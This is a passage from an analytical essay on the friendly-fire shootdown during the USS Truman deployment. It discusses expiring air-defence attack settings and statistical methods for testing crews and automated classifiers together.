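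Much of the preparation for the jets' return had already failed. The air wing's air defence briefing lacked full approval from the air defence commander and hadn't reached every unit. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that members of the watch team didn't understand "the departure and return to force plan". The watch was also changing as the jets came back, so a new team had to work out what the old one knew.

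The threat had not clearly ended either. The crew of the jet that the cruiser shot down at first thought the cruiser was firing at a drone they had been looking for. A commander who waits for a clear gap between attack and recovery may never get one, which is another reason to vary the threshold by area.

The attack setting normally stays in force until someone orders a change. Designers could instead make it expire after, say, 20 minutes unless the commander renews it. In the example with faulty equipment, leaving the attack setting on during the return adds a loss equal to about six jets, while letting it expire in the middle of the attack adds a loss equal to about ten. Expiry is better only if commanders would forget to relax the setting at least 1.7 times as often as they would forget to renew it. That seems likely, because incoming missiles remind a crew that it is under attack, but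 nothing comparable reminds it that the attack is over. The system should still sound a warning a few minutes before the setting expires.

### Testing the crew and the machine together

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* notes that states have a legal duty to test new weapons adequately, and that a weapon's reliability includes its ability to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. A single accuracy figure is a bad measure of that ability, because when 1% of contacts are hostile, a system that never fires is 99% accurate. Testers should report missed attacks as a share of attackers and false engagements as a share of harmless contacts, and give the number of trials behind each figure.

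To show with 95% confidence that a crew fires on fewer than one in 1,000 harmless contacts, testers need to present about 3,000 harmless contacts and see the crew fire on none of them. If attackers make up a realistic 1% of contacts, that trial would include only about 30 of them. A crew that stopped all 30 might still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. At one contact a minute, the trial would take about 50 hours.

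Testers can first run the machine alone on a very large number of recorded tracks, which takes little human time, to find the kinds of contact that it gets wrong. They can then put those contacts into long crew trials at a realistic rate. This is better than making half of the contacts hostile, which would be quicker but would soon teach the crew to expect attackers, and they might then fire more readily than on a normal watch. Testers should also run some trials with mostly hostile contacts, to represent a raid, and report them separately.

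Testers should present the same contacts to the crew alone, the machine alone and the two together. Otherwise, a force could buy an excellent classifier and not notice that its crews did better without it. Testers also need to record every alert that the crew rejected. Feldman and colleagues recommend that weapons keep a record connecting their inputs to their actions and recommendations. This would let testers see whether a crew had a good reason to reject an alert.

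Some trials should include faults that the crew doesn't know about. Testers could create eight conditions by combining working or faulty IFF, a display that does or doesn't reveal the fault, and traffic made up of attacking aircraft or friendly aircraft returning to base. They could add a watch change or a lost radio channel to each. Patriot crews made mistakes in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script, which suggests that a smooth demonstration is weak evidence of how a crew would handle unexpected events.

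Crews from different ships also have to practise together. According to The Aviationist, a shortage of refuelling ships cut a planned ten-day exercise for the *Gettysburg*'s strike group to two days. One strike group official told investigators that he would have liked more time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

The Navy has since introduced 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation, TWZ reports. A senior official told reporters he couldn't say "with full confidence" that the service had addressed everything that can happen, according to Breaking Defense. Nobody can promise that, but the Navy could measure whether the changes have worked. It could give crews that night's traffic in a simulator, with missiles added among the jets and the old IFF fault switched on in some runs. It could then count how many jets and how many missiles the crews shoot down. It would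 need to repeat the trial after major software updates, because an update that fixes one fault can introduce another.
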